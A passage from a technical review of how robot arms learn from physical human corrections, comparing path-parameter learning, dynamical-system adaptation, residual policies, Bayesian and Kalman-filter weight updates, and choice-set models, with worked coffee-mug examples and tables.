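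If the person only wants the mug to dip under a lamp near waypoint 2, and lowering it by 8, 6, 4 and 2 centimetres suits them exactly, the deforming robot needs one push. The learning robot plans to stay 9 centimetres low at waypoint 3, so the person has to push it up there and again at the next two waypoints. By the end, the weight on closeness to the table has fallen from 0.24 to about 0.1, which reflects neither the dip nor anything else the person cares about. The first push was identical in both cases, so the robot couldn't tell which kind of person was pushing it.

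### Learning the parameters of a path

A robot can also change the whole path without a reward function. In *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) have the designer choose a family of paths described by a short list of numbers, p. (They call the list θ, but it describes the path, not the person's reward.) For a stirring motion, p might hold the circle's radius and the position of its centre. A push changes p, which changes the whole path.

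The robot would like to reduce the error between its planned path and the one the person wants. It can't compute that error, because only the person knows the wanted path. Losey and O'Malley therefore assume that people push in proportion to the error:

u_H ∝ λ₁e_pos + λ₂e_vel

Here e_pos and e_vel are the errors in the planned position and velocity at that moment, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each matters. The robot takes half the squared size of the right-hand side as its loss and moves p downhill. The slope of that loss contains the unknown error only in the combination that the push is supposed to measure, so the robot can put the push in its place:

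ṗ = α(λ₁J_pos + λ₂J_vel)ᵀu_H

ṗ is the rate at which p changes. J_pos and J_vel record how the planned position and velocity would change if each entry of p changed slightly. The designer can work them out in advance, and α again sets the speed of learning.

The robot follows the path with a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that chooses torques to minimize a weighted sum of squared tracking error and squared effort. In practice, it yields to a push much as impedance control does. Losey and O'Malley also prove that pushes cannot make the combined system unstable if the path varies smoothly with p.

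In the mug example, this method and reward learning are equivalent. Raising the weight on closeness to the table only scales the best path's offsets, which stay in the ratio 5 : 8 : 9 : 8 : 5. A robot that stored this curve and learned a single number, its depth, would produce the replanned path without running a planner. It would also learn at the same relative rate, since a push at waypoint 5 would change the depth five-eighths as much as the same push at waypoint 2, just as it changed the reward weight by 0.15 instead of 0.24. The two methods differ once the best path is more than a scaled copy of one curve. If a vase is in the way, a planner can route the mug around it, while the stored curve may run through it.

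The choice of p also affects how much of the path a push changes. If p is a list of waypoints, the rule moves only the waypoints near the push, and the method reduces to local deformation.

#### Matching the planner in a simulation

Losey and O'Malley tested the rule on a simulated two-joint arm that was stirring with the wrong radius and centre. They compared it with learning an objective and replanning, which they treated as the best possible offline response. Both methods had similar final path errors, but the new rule took 0.022 milliseconds per update, compared with 86.3 milliseconds for replanning.

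Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that this was a favourable case. The simulated person pushed exactly as the rule assumes, without noise, and the family of paths included the right one. The speed advantage may also matter less than it seems from the figures. Losey and O'Malley argue that replanning takes more than a second in complex settings, but Schulman and colleagues reported 100 to 200 milliseconds for typical arm-planning problems. Losey and O'Malley concede that with two or three features, replanning already works online and may not be slow enough to justify their alternative.

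Another test broke the assumption that people push in response to where the robot's plan would take the arm. In a simulated kitchen, a person steered an arm away from a hot stove by reacting to the arm's current position. The total cost, which combines tracking error and the robot's effort, was 24.4% of the cost under shared control, where the person takes control at each touch and the plan never changes. It was 14.7% when the person pushed as assumed. So the rule does not depend heavily on people knowing the robot's plan.

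#### Twelve people with a wrist robot

In the user study, twelve people pushed the OpenWrist while a screen showed the correct path. They tried three controllers: the new rule, local deformation and shared control. In one task the robot's path was far from the correct one, in another it was close, and in the third the path was right but the timing was wrong. Losey and O'Malley gave the learning robot some parameters it did not need, so it could learn the wrong thing.

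When the path was wrong, the new rule led to significantly lower cost, less time spent pushing and smoother motion than either alternative. This was true even in the task that needed only small adjustments, where one might expect local deformation to do well.

| Average rating (1–7, higher is better) | Learning path parameters | Shared control | Local deformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot learned my trajectory | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
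| I could anticipate its behaviour | 5.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| It responded quickly | 6.0 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Correcting it took little effort | 5.1 | 4.9 | 1.4 |

A different baseline may explain the surprising rating of 1.4 for effort. In the earlier wrist experiment, deformation halved people's effort compared with a spring that always pulled back, but shared control gives way when touched.

Timing remained a problem. When the timing was wrong, the new rule still beat deformation on cost and interaction time, but it did not significantly beat shared control on either. One participant said "changing the speed of the robot was difficult". The robot had to match one particular sine wave, so even when people got the speed right, the robot could still be ahead of or behind the wave.

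The study is good evidence that changing the whole path works better than changing part of it. It did not include a robot that learned a reward and replanned, so it doesn't show whether inferring a reward would have worked even better.

### Adapting a dynamical system

The methods so far attach a time to every point on the path, so the arm falls behind schedule when someone holds it back. A dynamical system, here a rule that gives a desired velocity for each position of the arm regardless of the time, avoids this problem. The controller resists only the difference between the actual and desired velocity. With a damping of 100 newton-seconds per metre and a desired speed of 0.1 metres per second, holding the arm still takes 10 newtons, and the force does not build up while the person waits.

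In *From Human Physical Interaction To Online Motion Adaptation Using Parameterized Dynamical Systems* (Khoramshahi, Laurens and colleagues, 2018), pushes adjust the parameters of such a rule. In one demonstration, a KUKA arm polished a surface in circles, and a person could shift, stretch or rotate the pattern by guiding the arm through the new one. When the outside force exceeded 10 newtons, the robot compared the velocity its rule specified with the arm's actual velocity and changed the parameters to reduce the difference.

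The polishing pattern had five parameters, but the velocity error at any instant has only two components, so many combinations of parameters can fit one brief push. To tell them apart, the robot needs to observe the person's motion over enough of the pattern. In a pick-and-place task, it had to learn only two target coordinates at a time, and the parameters settled faster. The person could drag the arm to a new place, and the robot would return there on later rounds. The reward-learning method doesn't allow this, because it keeps the start and goal fixed when it deforms the path.

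Khoramshahi and Billard (2019), in *A Dynamical System Approach to Task-Adaptation in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, use pushes to choose between tasks the robot already knows. Each task i has its own velocity rule f_i, and the robot blends them:

ẋ_d = Σ b_i f_i(x)

ẋ_d is the desired velocity, and the beliefs b_i add up to 1. A belief rises when its task would produce a velocity close to the one the arm actually has. In a demonstration, an arm could polish in a line, polish in circles, press down on an object or retreat. Changing from one task to another took about a second of pushing, and for the first part of that the arm resisted.

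If the person lets go after the robot's belief in a task has passed 0.5, that belief climbs to 1 without further help. If they let go sooner, the robot may settle on the wrong task. Khoramshahi and Billard saw this happen when users assumed too early that the robot had understood, and they suggest announcing the current task on a display or with a spoken message.

Tasks also have to differ enough for the robot to tell them apart. For two tasks with equal speeds, the analysis guarantees a switch only if the desired directions differ by more than 60 degrees, although a person can sometimes overcome this limit by exaggerating the movement. *Task Adaptation in Industrial Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports a similar difficulty with seven operators who used a joystick instead of pushing the robot. When each task was a single dynamical system, an operator who wanted the robot to move along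 a surface also had to steer it into the surface, or it could settle on another task with a similar motion.

Both papers by the Khoramshahi group demonstrate their methods on real robots, but neither reports a study with participants. They show that the adaptation works when someone guides the arm suitably, but not how often an untrained person would guide it that way.

### What carries over to another task

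Losey and colleagues' main argument for rewards is that they generalise. If a person has pushed the arm closer to one table, the robot will also move closer to a second table. But the deformed mug path's offsets of 4, 8, 6, 4 and 2 centimetres were made for only one trip. If the robot copied them onto a path that cleared the second table by 5 centimetres, the mug would hit it.

How useful a learned reward is depends on the robot's task. A factory arm that repeats one job can store its deformed path and replay it, and Losey and O'Malley recommend local changes for such repeated tasks. The case for learning a reward is strongest for household robots, which rarely repeat the same movement. But that case rests mostly on reasoning and small simulations, since the JACO2 studies did not test transfer.

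However, the robot can only learn a reward from features it already has, and a mistaken inference affects every waypoint where that feature applies. A mistaken deformation has less effect farther from the push and disappears when the robot discards the path, while a wrong weight can carry over to the robot's next task.

Losey and O'Malley's kitchen simulation shows how the spread does harm. The simulated person had a second preference, to keep the arm away from their body, but the robot's family of paths had no parameter for it. When the person pushed the arm away from themselves, the robot interpreted the push as a correction about the stove. The more the person cared about distance from their body, the worse the robot did, until shared control, which learns nothing, performed better.

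That robot had no reward function. It went wrong because it explained a push with a few quantities that shape the entire path, and robots do this whether they learn path parameters or reward weights. Losey and O'Malley point out that the designer can avoid this problem by using waypoints as the parameters, since some list of waypoints can represent any path. But then the robot no longer learns anything from a push about the rest of the task. A designer who is unsure of the features therefore has a good reason to prefer deformation, but gives up most of the benefit of learning.

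### Corrections that train a policy

Much recent work on corrections uses robots that have neither an explicit reward function nor a planned path. These robots run an imitation policy, a neural network trained on demonstrations to turn camera images and joint positions into actions. The policy can carry out most of a task and still fail at the step that needs precision.

Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, leave the policy unchanged and train a small addition to it, called a residual, that adjusts its actions. Their method, Adaptive Residual Correction, begins with a person watching the robot and nudging it when necessary. The person uses a handheld controller, not a hand on the arm. The robot takes two things from the nudges:

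- *When to adjust.* A classifier learns to recognise the five time steps before each correction began, so that it can later switch the residual on in similar situations.
- *In which directions to adjust.* The corrections moved the arm's seven joints in a few coordinated ways. Two or three directions accounted for at least 96% of their squared size, and the residual can only move the arm along those.

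The robot tries out its own adjustments instead of copying the size or sign of the nudges. It chooses which to keep through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward for doing the task. Singh and colleagues' reason for this, which is also relevant to learning from pushes, is that a correction can look sensible at the time and still lead to failure, for example when moving a cup into line knocks over something else.

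They collected about 8 to 10 corrected attempts for each of three tasks, then ran two rounds of practice without a person. For comparison, they trained another residual to imitate the corrections directly.

| Successes out of 12 | Original policy | Imitating the corrections | Adaptive Residual Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker into a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
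| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Imitating the corrections produced 11 successes overall, against 12 for ignoring them, and made tray stacking worse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because the imitating residual could move all seven joints freely, while Singh and colleagues' own method could adjust only in restricted directions. They also trained an imitating version with the same restriction, and it made much larger adjustments than their method, but they report no success rates for it. With twelve attempts per task, the difference on the marker task could easily be chance.

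The timing of the training data had a clearer effect. In ten later attempts by the original policy, a classifier trained on the moments before a correction switched on every time, while one trained on moments during a correction never did. During a correction, the person has already moved the arm somewhere the policy would not have gone, so those moments poorly represent the situations the robot will encounter when it works alone.

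Other systems use corrections differently. As Singh and colleagues describe them, HIL-SERL (2025) uses people's interventions in reinforcement learning on a real robot, and SiLRI (2025) balances imitating an intervention against improving on it, since the person may not have acted well. FlowDAgger and UniSteer (both 2026) turn corrections into training targets for a network that steers an existing policy.

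Unlike learning from pushes, Adaptive Residual Correction needs no hand-written features, which removes the designer's biggest burden. However, corrections can't change the task in progress, because the robot has to practise before it benefits from them. What it learns is also harder to inspect. A designer can see that a weight of 0.24 on closeness to the table is too high, but can't read a preference from a direction in joint space and a trained network. Each task needs its own corrections, and Singh and colleagues warn that the classifier may depend on who supplied them, since people differ in when they step in.

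The method also needs a reward from somewhere else. This is easy for stacking trays, because success can be judged by whether the trays end up stacked. The person with the mug has no such test. The arm delivers the coffee at either height, so a reward for delivery alone would not favor keeping the mug low, however often someone had nudged it down.

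## How close is the weight update to proper Bayesian inference?

The case for learning a reward depends on the weights being a fair interpretation of the pushes. Bajcsy et al. and Losey et al. start from Bayes' rule and simplify it to a single addition, θ̂ + αΔΦ. Much of the departure from Bayesian inference comes from how they approximate the normaliser Z(θ). With a more complete approximation, the push in the mug example would still raise the weight on closeness to the table, but by less, and holding the push for longer would make far less difference.

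### The exact gradient

In the trajectory-level model, the log-probability of an intended trajectory is θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖² − log Z(θ). To find which way the weights should move, the robot needs the slope of this expression with respect to θ. The first term contributes Φ(ξ_H) and the effort term contributes nothing. The slope of log Z(θ) is

(1/Z(θ)) ∫ Φ(ξ) exp(θ·Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²) dξ

This is an average of the feature counts of all the paths the person might have intended, each weighted by its probability under θ. Writing that average as E_θ[Φ(ξ)], the exact gradient is

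∇ log P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) = Φ(ξ_H) − E_θ[Φ(ξ)]

A weight should therefore rise if the intended trajectory has more of a feature than someone with weights θ would ask for on average. The published update replaces this average with Φ(ξ_R), the feature count of the robot's own plan.

The substitution causes little error if the intended paths cluster tightly around ξ_R, which happens when λ is large and people rarely ask for big changes. The error is also small if the paths scatter evenly around ξ_R and the features are nearly linear over that range, because a path 5 centimetres above ξ_R then cancels one 5 centimetres below it. Even with linear features, the paths' average feature count will differ from the plan's if they centre on somewhere other than ξ_R.

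In the mug example, the published gradient of 0.48 is exactly right at the starting weight of 0. Closeness to the table is a linear feature, and the robot's plan is also the best path at that weight, so the scatter centres on it. If the person's weight is instead 0.24, the value the update arrives at, and effort carries no penalty (λ = 0), they would on average ask for the replanned path. That path lowers the five free waypoints by 35 centimetres in total and gains 0.70 in closeness. The published gradient is still 0.48 at this weight, but the exact gradient is 0.48 − 0.70 = −0.22, so the evidence from the push already favours a smaller weight.

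A robot could estimate the average by sampling trajectories. For learning from demonstrations, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* replaces the integral with a sum over 1,500 trajectories, generated by running TrajOpt on randomly drawn weights. Bobu and colleagues say they cannot justify this sampling scheme theoretically, but they found that it worked well. At 150 milliseconds per trajectory, generating the set would take almost four minutes. A robot can take that long to learn from a demonstration after it ends, but to learn during a push it would have to prepare the samples in advance.

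### What the Laplace step leaves out

A Laplace approximation can keep much more of the average than the published one does. Let g be the slope of the exponent at ξ_R, and let H be its curvature there with the sign reversed, so that H is positive when ξ_R sits on a peak. For a small change of path δ, the exponent is approximately

θ·Φ(ξ_R) + gᵀδ − ½δᵀHδ

If H is positive definite, the integral over δ is a Gaussian one with a known answer:

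log Z(θ) ≈ θ·Φ(ξ_R) + ½gᵀH⁻¹g − ½log|H| + constant

Subtracting this from the numerator's exponent gives the full approximation:

log P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) ≈ θ·ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖² + ½log|H| − ½gᵀH⁻¹g + constant

The published version omits the terms after the effort term. Since g and H both generally change with θ, the omitted terms affect which weights are most probable.

The quantity ½gᵀH⁻¹g is the amount by which the exponent would rise if the path moved from ξ_R to the best nearby path under θ. The published likelihood leaves this term out and compares ξ_H only with the robot's plan, so a huge weight on closeness gives a downward push an extremely high likelihood. The full version subtracts the term, which means comparing ξ_H with the best path that a person with those weights could have asked for. Someone with a huge weight on closeness would have wanted the mug far lower than one modest push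 suggests, so the modest push is evidence against that weight.

Both papers expand around ξ_R because it is the robot's best guess at the optimal path. This is a good choice at the current estimate θ̂. If no constraint stops the planner from improving the path further, the reward and the effort penalty are both flat at ξ_R, so g is zero. But the MAP estimate comes from comparing θ̂ with other weights, and under those weights ξ_R is usually not the best path, so g isn't zero. Even at θ̂, g can differ from zero if the plan runs along a joint limit or the table surface, or if the planner hasn't yet replanned with the latest weights.

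The other missing term, ½log|H|, favours weights under which the reward drops steeply away from ξ_R. It makes no difference in the mug example when the robot learns only the weight on closeness, because that feature is linear and has no curvature.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, used the same approximation to learn rewards from demonstrations and kept the gradient and curvature terms. They expanded the reward around the demonstrated path, so the path's reward appears in both the numerator and the normaliser and cancels. This leaves only those two terms and a constant in the likelihood. The most probable reward function is one that puts the demonstration near the top of a steep peak.

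The update for pushes therefore drops every term in Levine and Koltun's likelihood and keeps a reward difference that their likelihood does not contain. If Bajcsy and colleagues had expanded around ξ_H and omitted the same terms, nothing that depends on θ would have remained. How much information the shortened likelihood contains thus depends on the expansion point.

Computing time is not a strong reason for the omission. Most of the computation in Levine and Koltun's likelihood goes into solving one system of linear equations, which takes time proportional to the cube of the path length. They consider this feasible for paths of moderate length, and a version that linearises the dynamics takes time proportional to the length. For a seven-joint arm and a path of 100 waypoints, a modern processor can solve the resulting system of 700 unknowns in milliseconds.

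A more serious difficulty is that the log-determinant is undefined when the determinant isn't positive, which can happen when the path lies in a valley of the reward instead of on a peak. Levine and Koltun handle this by adding an artificial feature with constant curvature and gradually reducing its weight to zero. In learning from pushes, the effort penalty could serve the same purpose, since it adds 2λ to every diagonal entry of H. The designer would then have to choose λ, which the published update doesn't require.

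### Counting one push many times

The mug example is simple enough to work out with the missing terms restored. The figures below are derived from the published model and the example's numbers, and are not a published finding.

The exponent in this example is exactly quadratic, so the Laplace approximation introduces no error. With λ = 0, g is 2θ at each free waypoint, H is 24A, and ½gᵀH⁻¹g comes to 1.458θ². The log-likelihood of the push is then

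0.48θ − 1.458θ²

This log-likelihood peaks at θ = 0.165 even without a prior. At that weight, the best path lowers the waypoints by 24 centimetres in total, as the intended trajectory does. The simplified log-likelihood, 0.48θ, has a peak only when the prior is added.

The missing term matters most when a push lasts for many time steps. Suppose the robot samples the same force N times while its plan stays fixed. The simplified log-likelihood becomes N × 0.48θ, and the weight moves N times as far. The fuller log-likelihood is also multiplied by N, but this doesn't move its peak from 0.165. The table includes the prior with α = 0.5, so the fuller estimate starts below that peak and approaches it as N grows.

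| Samples from one push | Published update | Fuller likelihood | Its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 12 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

A half-second push at 100 samples a second would give a weight of 12, which would press most of the planned path down onto the table. A designer would notice this and reduce α. With α = 0.01, the same push brings the weight to 0.24, but a one-second push with the same force brings it to 0.48. Under the published rule, someone who pushes for twice as long always appears to want twice as much.

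The fuller likelihood only partly corrects for repeated counting. Its standard deviation still falls from 0.45 to 0.08, as if fifty people had each pushed once, so the robot would be far too sure of what it had learned from a single decision. Its peak also stays fixed only while the plan is unchanged. If the robot replans during the push, each new sample is treated as a request for a path below the latest plan, and the fuller estimate rises too. It rises more slowly because it depends on the average of the requests rather than their sum.

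In the published loop, the person provides the missing limit by letting go when the arm is low enough. This works if the plan responds quickly and the person pays attention, but fails if someone rests a hand on the arm or keeps pressing because the task is difficult to monitor.

#### The effort penalty returns

With λ = 0, the model assumes that people don't mind the effort of pushing, so anyone who wanted the mug lower would have pushed harder. A positive λ allows for people who stop short of what they want. The next table shows how this changes the estimate from a single sample.

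| λ (per square metre) | Typical scatter at waypoint 3 | Weight after one sample, with the prior | Peak without the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 cm | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 14 cm | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 120 | 6 cm | 0.23 | 6.0 |

As λ grows, the intended paths cluster around the plan and the estimate approaches the published 0.24. The published update is therefore a good approximation for a single sample if people strongly prefer not to push. It is less accurate over repeated samples. With λ = 120, fifty samples give a weight of 4.0, only a third of the published update's 12.

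The choice of λ also determines how the robot interprets a correction. When λ is small, the robot treats the pushed path as roughly the best one the person can imagine, as it would treat a demonstration. When λ is large, it treats the path as a small improvement, which fits corrections better but leaves the person's real preference very uncertain. The peak moves from 0.16 to 6.0 on the same evidence as λ changes. The published update avoids choosing λ by using a likelihood with no peak, so the estimate depends on α instead.

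#### When the full integral misleads

Restoring every term can also make the inference worse. Suppose the robot could also learn the weight on path length, starting from 24, with the weight on closeness still at 0 and λ = 0. The planned path is the shortest one, so any push lengthens it. The published update then lowers the weight on path length a little, but the exact gradient raises it.

This happens because the normaliser includes every possible path, and most of them zigzag. Under the model, the free waypoints scatter by 19 to 25 centimetres, and an average path adds 0.104 to the path-length cost before weighting. The example push adds only 0.0024. Because the intended trajectory is so much smoother than average, the fuller likelihood peaks at a weight above 1,000, which implies that the person has a very strong preference for short paths.

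But the person didn't choose that smoothness. The deformation rule turns every push into a smooth change, so nobody could have asked for a zigzag. To remove this error, the robot would have to normalise over the pushes a person could make instead of over all paths. Losey and colleagues avoid it in their simulations by keeping the weight on path length fixed. The peak of 0.165 for closeness comes from the same integral over paths, so it is correct for the published model but may not be right about the person.

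Repeated counting also assumes that corrections are independent once θ is known. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* drops this assumption and scores each sequence of corrections against the best sequence that someone with weights θ could have given. In its study of nine people moving two robot arms, this method identified the right reward out of three candidates 82% of the time. Treating the corrections as independent identified it 31% of the time, about the same as guessing.

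### The comparison with the QMDP solution

Losey and colleagues' evidence that the simplifications worsen performance only slightly is a simulation comparing the published update with the full QMDP solution. When the simulated person pushed according to the original observation model, the published update's normalised regret was 0.62, about 13% higher than the full solution's 0.55.

Losey and colleagues also ran a version in which the person guided the robot back to the desired path whenever it strayed too far. The QMDP robot learned faster and again had less regret. They attribute its lower regret to the person having to correct it at one fewer time step.

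This very small test covers one planar task, with one weight to learn and two possible values for that weight. It also measures the effect of several simplifications together, so it doesn't show how much of the extra regret comes from omitting the Laplace terms and how much from reducing the belief to one number or reading each push as a request for a whole path.

Allowing only two values also hides the risk of overshooting. Suppose that each push is nine times as likely from someone whose weight is 1 as from someone whose weight is 0. If the probability that the weight is 1 starts at 0.1, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.5, 0.9 and then 0.99 over three pushes. An additive update could also start at 0.1, with a step size chosen so that the first push takes it to 0.5, much as Losey and colleagues chose theirs. The second push would then take it to 0.9, matching Bayes' rule again, but the third would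 take it to 1.3, which is impossible for a probability. In a short task where the person stops pushing once the robot behaves well, the difference may never appear.

A harder test would give the robot several continuous weights and vary how long the person pushes, while keeping α fixed. It would take longer to run, but a two-joint arm with two weights on a coarse grid might still be manageable.

### What a single estimate loses

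The MAP estimate also discards the robot's uncertainty. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives the example of a robot carrying coffee near a laptop and a table. The person pushes the robot away from the laptop, which also moves it away from the nearby table. A robot that keeps only one estimate learns to avoid both, even though it has good evidence about the laptop and very little about the table. The person might be happy for it to cross the table.

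Grid-based beliefs preserve differences in uncertainty. In one of Bobu and colleagues' examples, a computer-generated demonstration and a person's noisier one both keep a cup close to the table. The two lead to the same most probable weights, so a single estimate could not distinguish them, but the probability is much more spread out after the noisier demonstration.

Losey and O'Malley track uncertainty with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is θ, which may drift slightly between corrections, and the measurement is the feature count of the corrected path. Their update is

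θ̂ ← θ̂ + K(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

The feature difference is the same as before, but a matrix K, called the gain, replaces the step size α. To compute it, the robot needs J, which records how the feature counts of the best path would change if each weight changed slightly. With P for the covariance of the estimate, M for the drift in the person's preferences and N for the noise in their corrections, the filter uses

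K = (P + M)Jᵀ[J(P + M)Jᵀ + N]⁻¹

and then reduces the covariance to (I − KJ)(P + M). If the robot is unsure about a weight, K is large and the next correction moves it a long way. As evidence accumulates, the steps get smaller, though drift stops them from shrinking to nothing. Because K is a matrix, a change in one feature count can also alter the weight on another feature if the robot's uncertainty about the two is linked.

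In the mug example, the filter can reproduce the fuller likelihood exactly. J is 2.92 because raising the weight on closeness by 1 raises the best path's closeness count by that much. If the noise variance is also 2.92, as the trajectory model implies with λ = 0, and the preferences don't drift, K is 0.20 for the first correction. The new weight is 0.20 × 0.48, or about 0.10, as in the first row of the earlier table. K falls to 0.13 for the next correction, whereas α stays at 0.5.

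The agreement also reveals an assumption, because the filter treats the person as trying to show the robot the optimal path and missing by some random amount. Losey and O'Malley recognise that this is analogous to learning from noisy demonstrations, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe a correction as only an improvement on what the robot was doing. To check whether the mismatch matters, they tested the filter on a simulated person who corrected only the waypoint with the largest error, moving it towards the path the person wanted.

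#### Evidence from simulated corrections

The robot in these simulations had to learn two weights, with true values of +1 and −1, and started from an estimate of 0 for both. It received one correction in each of a series of environments, drawn from 48 combinations of starting, laptop and table positions. Losey and O'Malley ran the Kalman filter and the ordinary additive update 100 times each. The filter learned faster, measured both by the error in the weights and by the reward lost across all 48 environments.

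The comparison was favorable to the additive update in one respect. Its step size at each iteration was the filter's average gain across all runs, so its steps could shrink over time, which a constant α does not allow. The filter therefore did better because it adjusted its gain to the particular environment and feature, and the gap might have been larger with a constant α.

However, a simulated person made the corrections, one for each finished path proposal, so the filter never had to process fifty force samples from the same half-second. Treating those samples as fifty measurements would make the filter's covariance shrink much too fast, as with the fuller likelihood. A designer could instead wait until the push ended and treat it as one measurement, but the robot would then learn nothing during the push.

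#### Using the uncertainty

Losey and O'Malley propose two uses for the covariance. One is for teaching, when the robot can choose the environment in which a correction would reduce its uncertainty most. It can compute the predicted reduction beforehand because the prediction doesn't depend on what the person does. Choosing environments this way was especially helpful in one simulation where the robot began with a good estimate for the coffee feature and a poor one for the table. If the laptop is far from the planned path, small corrections don't change the laptop feature, so the robot learns nothing about it. A robot already carrying a mug to the table can't choose its environment, so the method is for teaching sessions and not for corrections in the middle of a task.

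After teaching, the robot can plan cautiously. It considers its best estimate of the weights and the estimates one standard deviation away in each direction, which makes five sets of weights for two features. It finds the highest reward achievable under each set, then plans for the set where that reward is lowest. In the laptop example, a robot that was unsure about the table kept away from it. This could annoy someone who wanted the coffee carried across the table, but it is a reasonable default when nobody is there to correct the arm. Losey and O'Malley illustrate this behaviour with a few planned paths but do not measure whether it leads to better results.

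Storing the covariance takes little memory, since three weights need a matrix of only nine numbers. Computing J is harder, because measuring how the best path responds to a weight generally means planning again with that weight changed. Losey and colleagues encountered the same derivative when deriving their single-feature rule. They judged it too hard to evaluate in real time and assumed instead that each weight mainly affects its own feature. With two weights to learn, estimating J directly would take at least two extra plans per correction, or about 300 milliseconds at the speeds Schulman and colleagues reported for TrajOpt.

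## Which alternatives is a person choosing among when they push?

To interpret a push correctly, a robot must compare it with what else the person could have done at that moment. If the robot instead compares the pushed path with every possible path, the alternatives include zigzags that no push could have produced.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make these alternatives an explicit part of reward learning. They model every kind of guidance, from a full demonstration to a press of the off switch, as a choice from a set of options. Nobody has to list the options, and the person may not consciously weigh them. The model also needs a grounding, a rule that turns each option into a trajectory, because a reward function scores trajectories, not pushes or button presses.

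### From options to trajectories

Write C for the choice set and ψ(c) for the trajectory that the grounding assigns to option c. The probability that a person with weights θ chooses c is

P(c | θ) = exp(β θ·Φ(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β θ·Φ(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks high-reward options. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows the best option takes almost all the probability. (A robot can also estimate β from a correction, which is one way to detect a missing feature.) Bayes' rule then turns the choice into a new belief about θ.

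Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. If the robot knows only how far someone's choices fall short of the best available reward on average, the exponential is the distribution that assumes the least beyond that, and each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β. This argument makes the formula a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

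When a person corrects the arm, their options are all the displacements Δq they could give it at that moment. The grounding maps each displacement to a trajectory, ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq, which is the robot's plan deformed with its two ends held in place. Other kinds of feedback differ in their options, their grounding or both.

| Feedback | Options | Trajectory for each option |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Every displacement of the arm at that moment | The robot's plan, deformed to match |
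| Demonstration | Every trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | Two trajectories that the robot shows | The trajectory itself |
| Improvement | The robot's plan and the person's better version | The trajectory itself |
| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Stand still from now until the end, or continue with the plan |

A comparison between two trajectories rules out the half of the possible weight directions under which the rejected trajectory scores higher. A demonstration usually rules out more, because the chosen trajectory has to do well against all the others. In Jeon and colleagues' small grid world example, a demonstration shows that the person wants the robot to reach the goal, because some of the alternatives end elsewhere. A correction can't show this, because every deformed path ends at the goal.

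The grounding can also make the robot learn the wrong thing. Suppose someone switches the arm off at waypoint 2 because the mug looks too high. The robot compares its plan, which lowers the mug to the table, with a path that holds the mug at its current height until the task would have ended. The mug stays further from the table on that path, so a robot that could learn only the weight on closeness to the table would reduce that weight, which is the opposite of what the person wanted.

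Jeon and colleagues cite Bajcsy and colleagues' method as an example of learning from corrections in this way. The method does use the deformation as its grounding, but its derivation starts with an integral over all paths and ends with a comparison against ξ_R alone, so it never normalises over the pushes a person could have made.

### Three options for the mug

Suppose the person beside the arm can push down as before, do nothing, or push up equally hard. These options change the closeness count by 0.48, 0 and −0.48 relative to the plan. The robot considers two possible weights on closeness, 0 and 0.24, which start out equally likely, and it uses β = 20. The example ignores the extra path length that a push causes, to keep the arithmetic short.

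Someone whose weight is 0.24 pushes down 90% of the time, does nothing 9% of the time and pushes up 1% of the time. Someone whose weight is 0 doesn't care where the mug goes, so they pick each option a third of the time. After a downward push, the probability that the weight is 0.24 is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.33), or 0.73.

The published update scores the push only by its reward relative to ξ_R. A weight of 0.24 then makes the push e^2.3, or about ten times, as likely as a weight of 0 does, so the robot gives the 0.24 weight a probability of 0.91. The robot is overconfident because it ignores how often an indifferent person would have pushed down anyway. Assuming a more reliable person (a larger β) makes the error worse, because the published update's probability approaches 1 while the normalised probability approaches 0.75.

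The answer also depends on which options the robot includes.

| Options the robot considers | Chance of this push if the weight is 0.24 | Chance if the weight is 0 | Probability of 0.24 after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push down | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Push down, do nothing | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Push down, do nothing, push up | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| The same three, and push down twice as hard | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

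Adding a harder push to the alternatives reverses the conclusion. Under the robot's model, someone who wanted the mug lower would nearly always have chosen the harder push, so the robot treats the gentler one as evidence that they don't care how high the mug is. That conclusion is wrong if frailty or a stiff robot arm kept the person from pushing harder.

### Options that people don't have

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) examines the same mistake in learning from demonstrations. In its example, a person uses a joystick to steer an assistive arm carrying a cup of coffee, and their best attempt spills three-quarters of it. A robot that assumes the person could have demonstrated any motion infers that they like spilling coffee, because most other motions would have spilled less.

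A robot will never know the exact choice set, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask whether it is safer to include too many options or too few. They prove that, if people always choose their best option, a robot that includes too many can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that includes too few at worst learns nothing. The best option in a large set is still the best when some of the others are removed, so leaving out options never rules out the true reward, but adding options that the person doesn't have can.

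The guarantee doesn't cover people who sometimes choose badly. If the harder push in the table was available, leaving it out of the alternatives raises the probability assigned to the value 0.24 from 0.26 to 0.73. For someone who doesn't care about height, that moves the robot's belief away from the truth.

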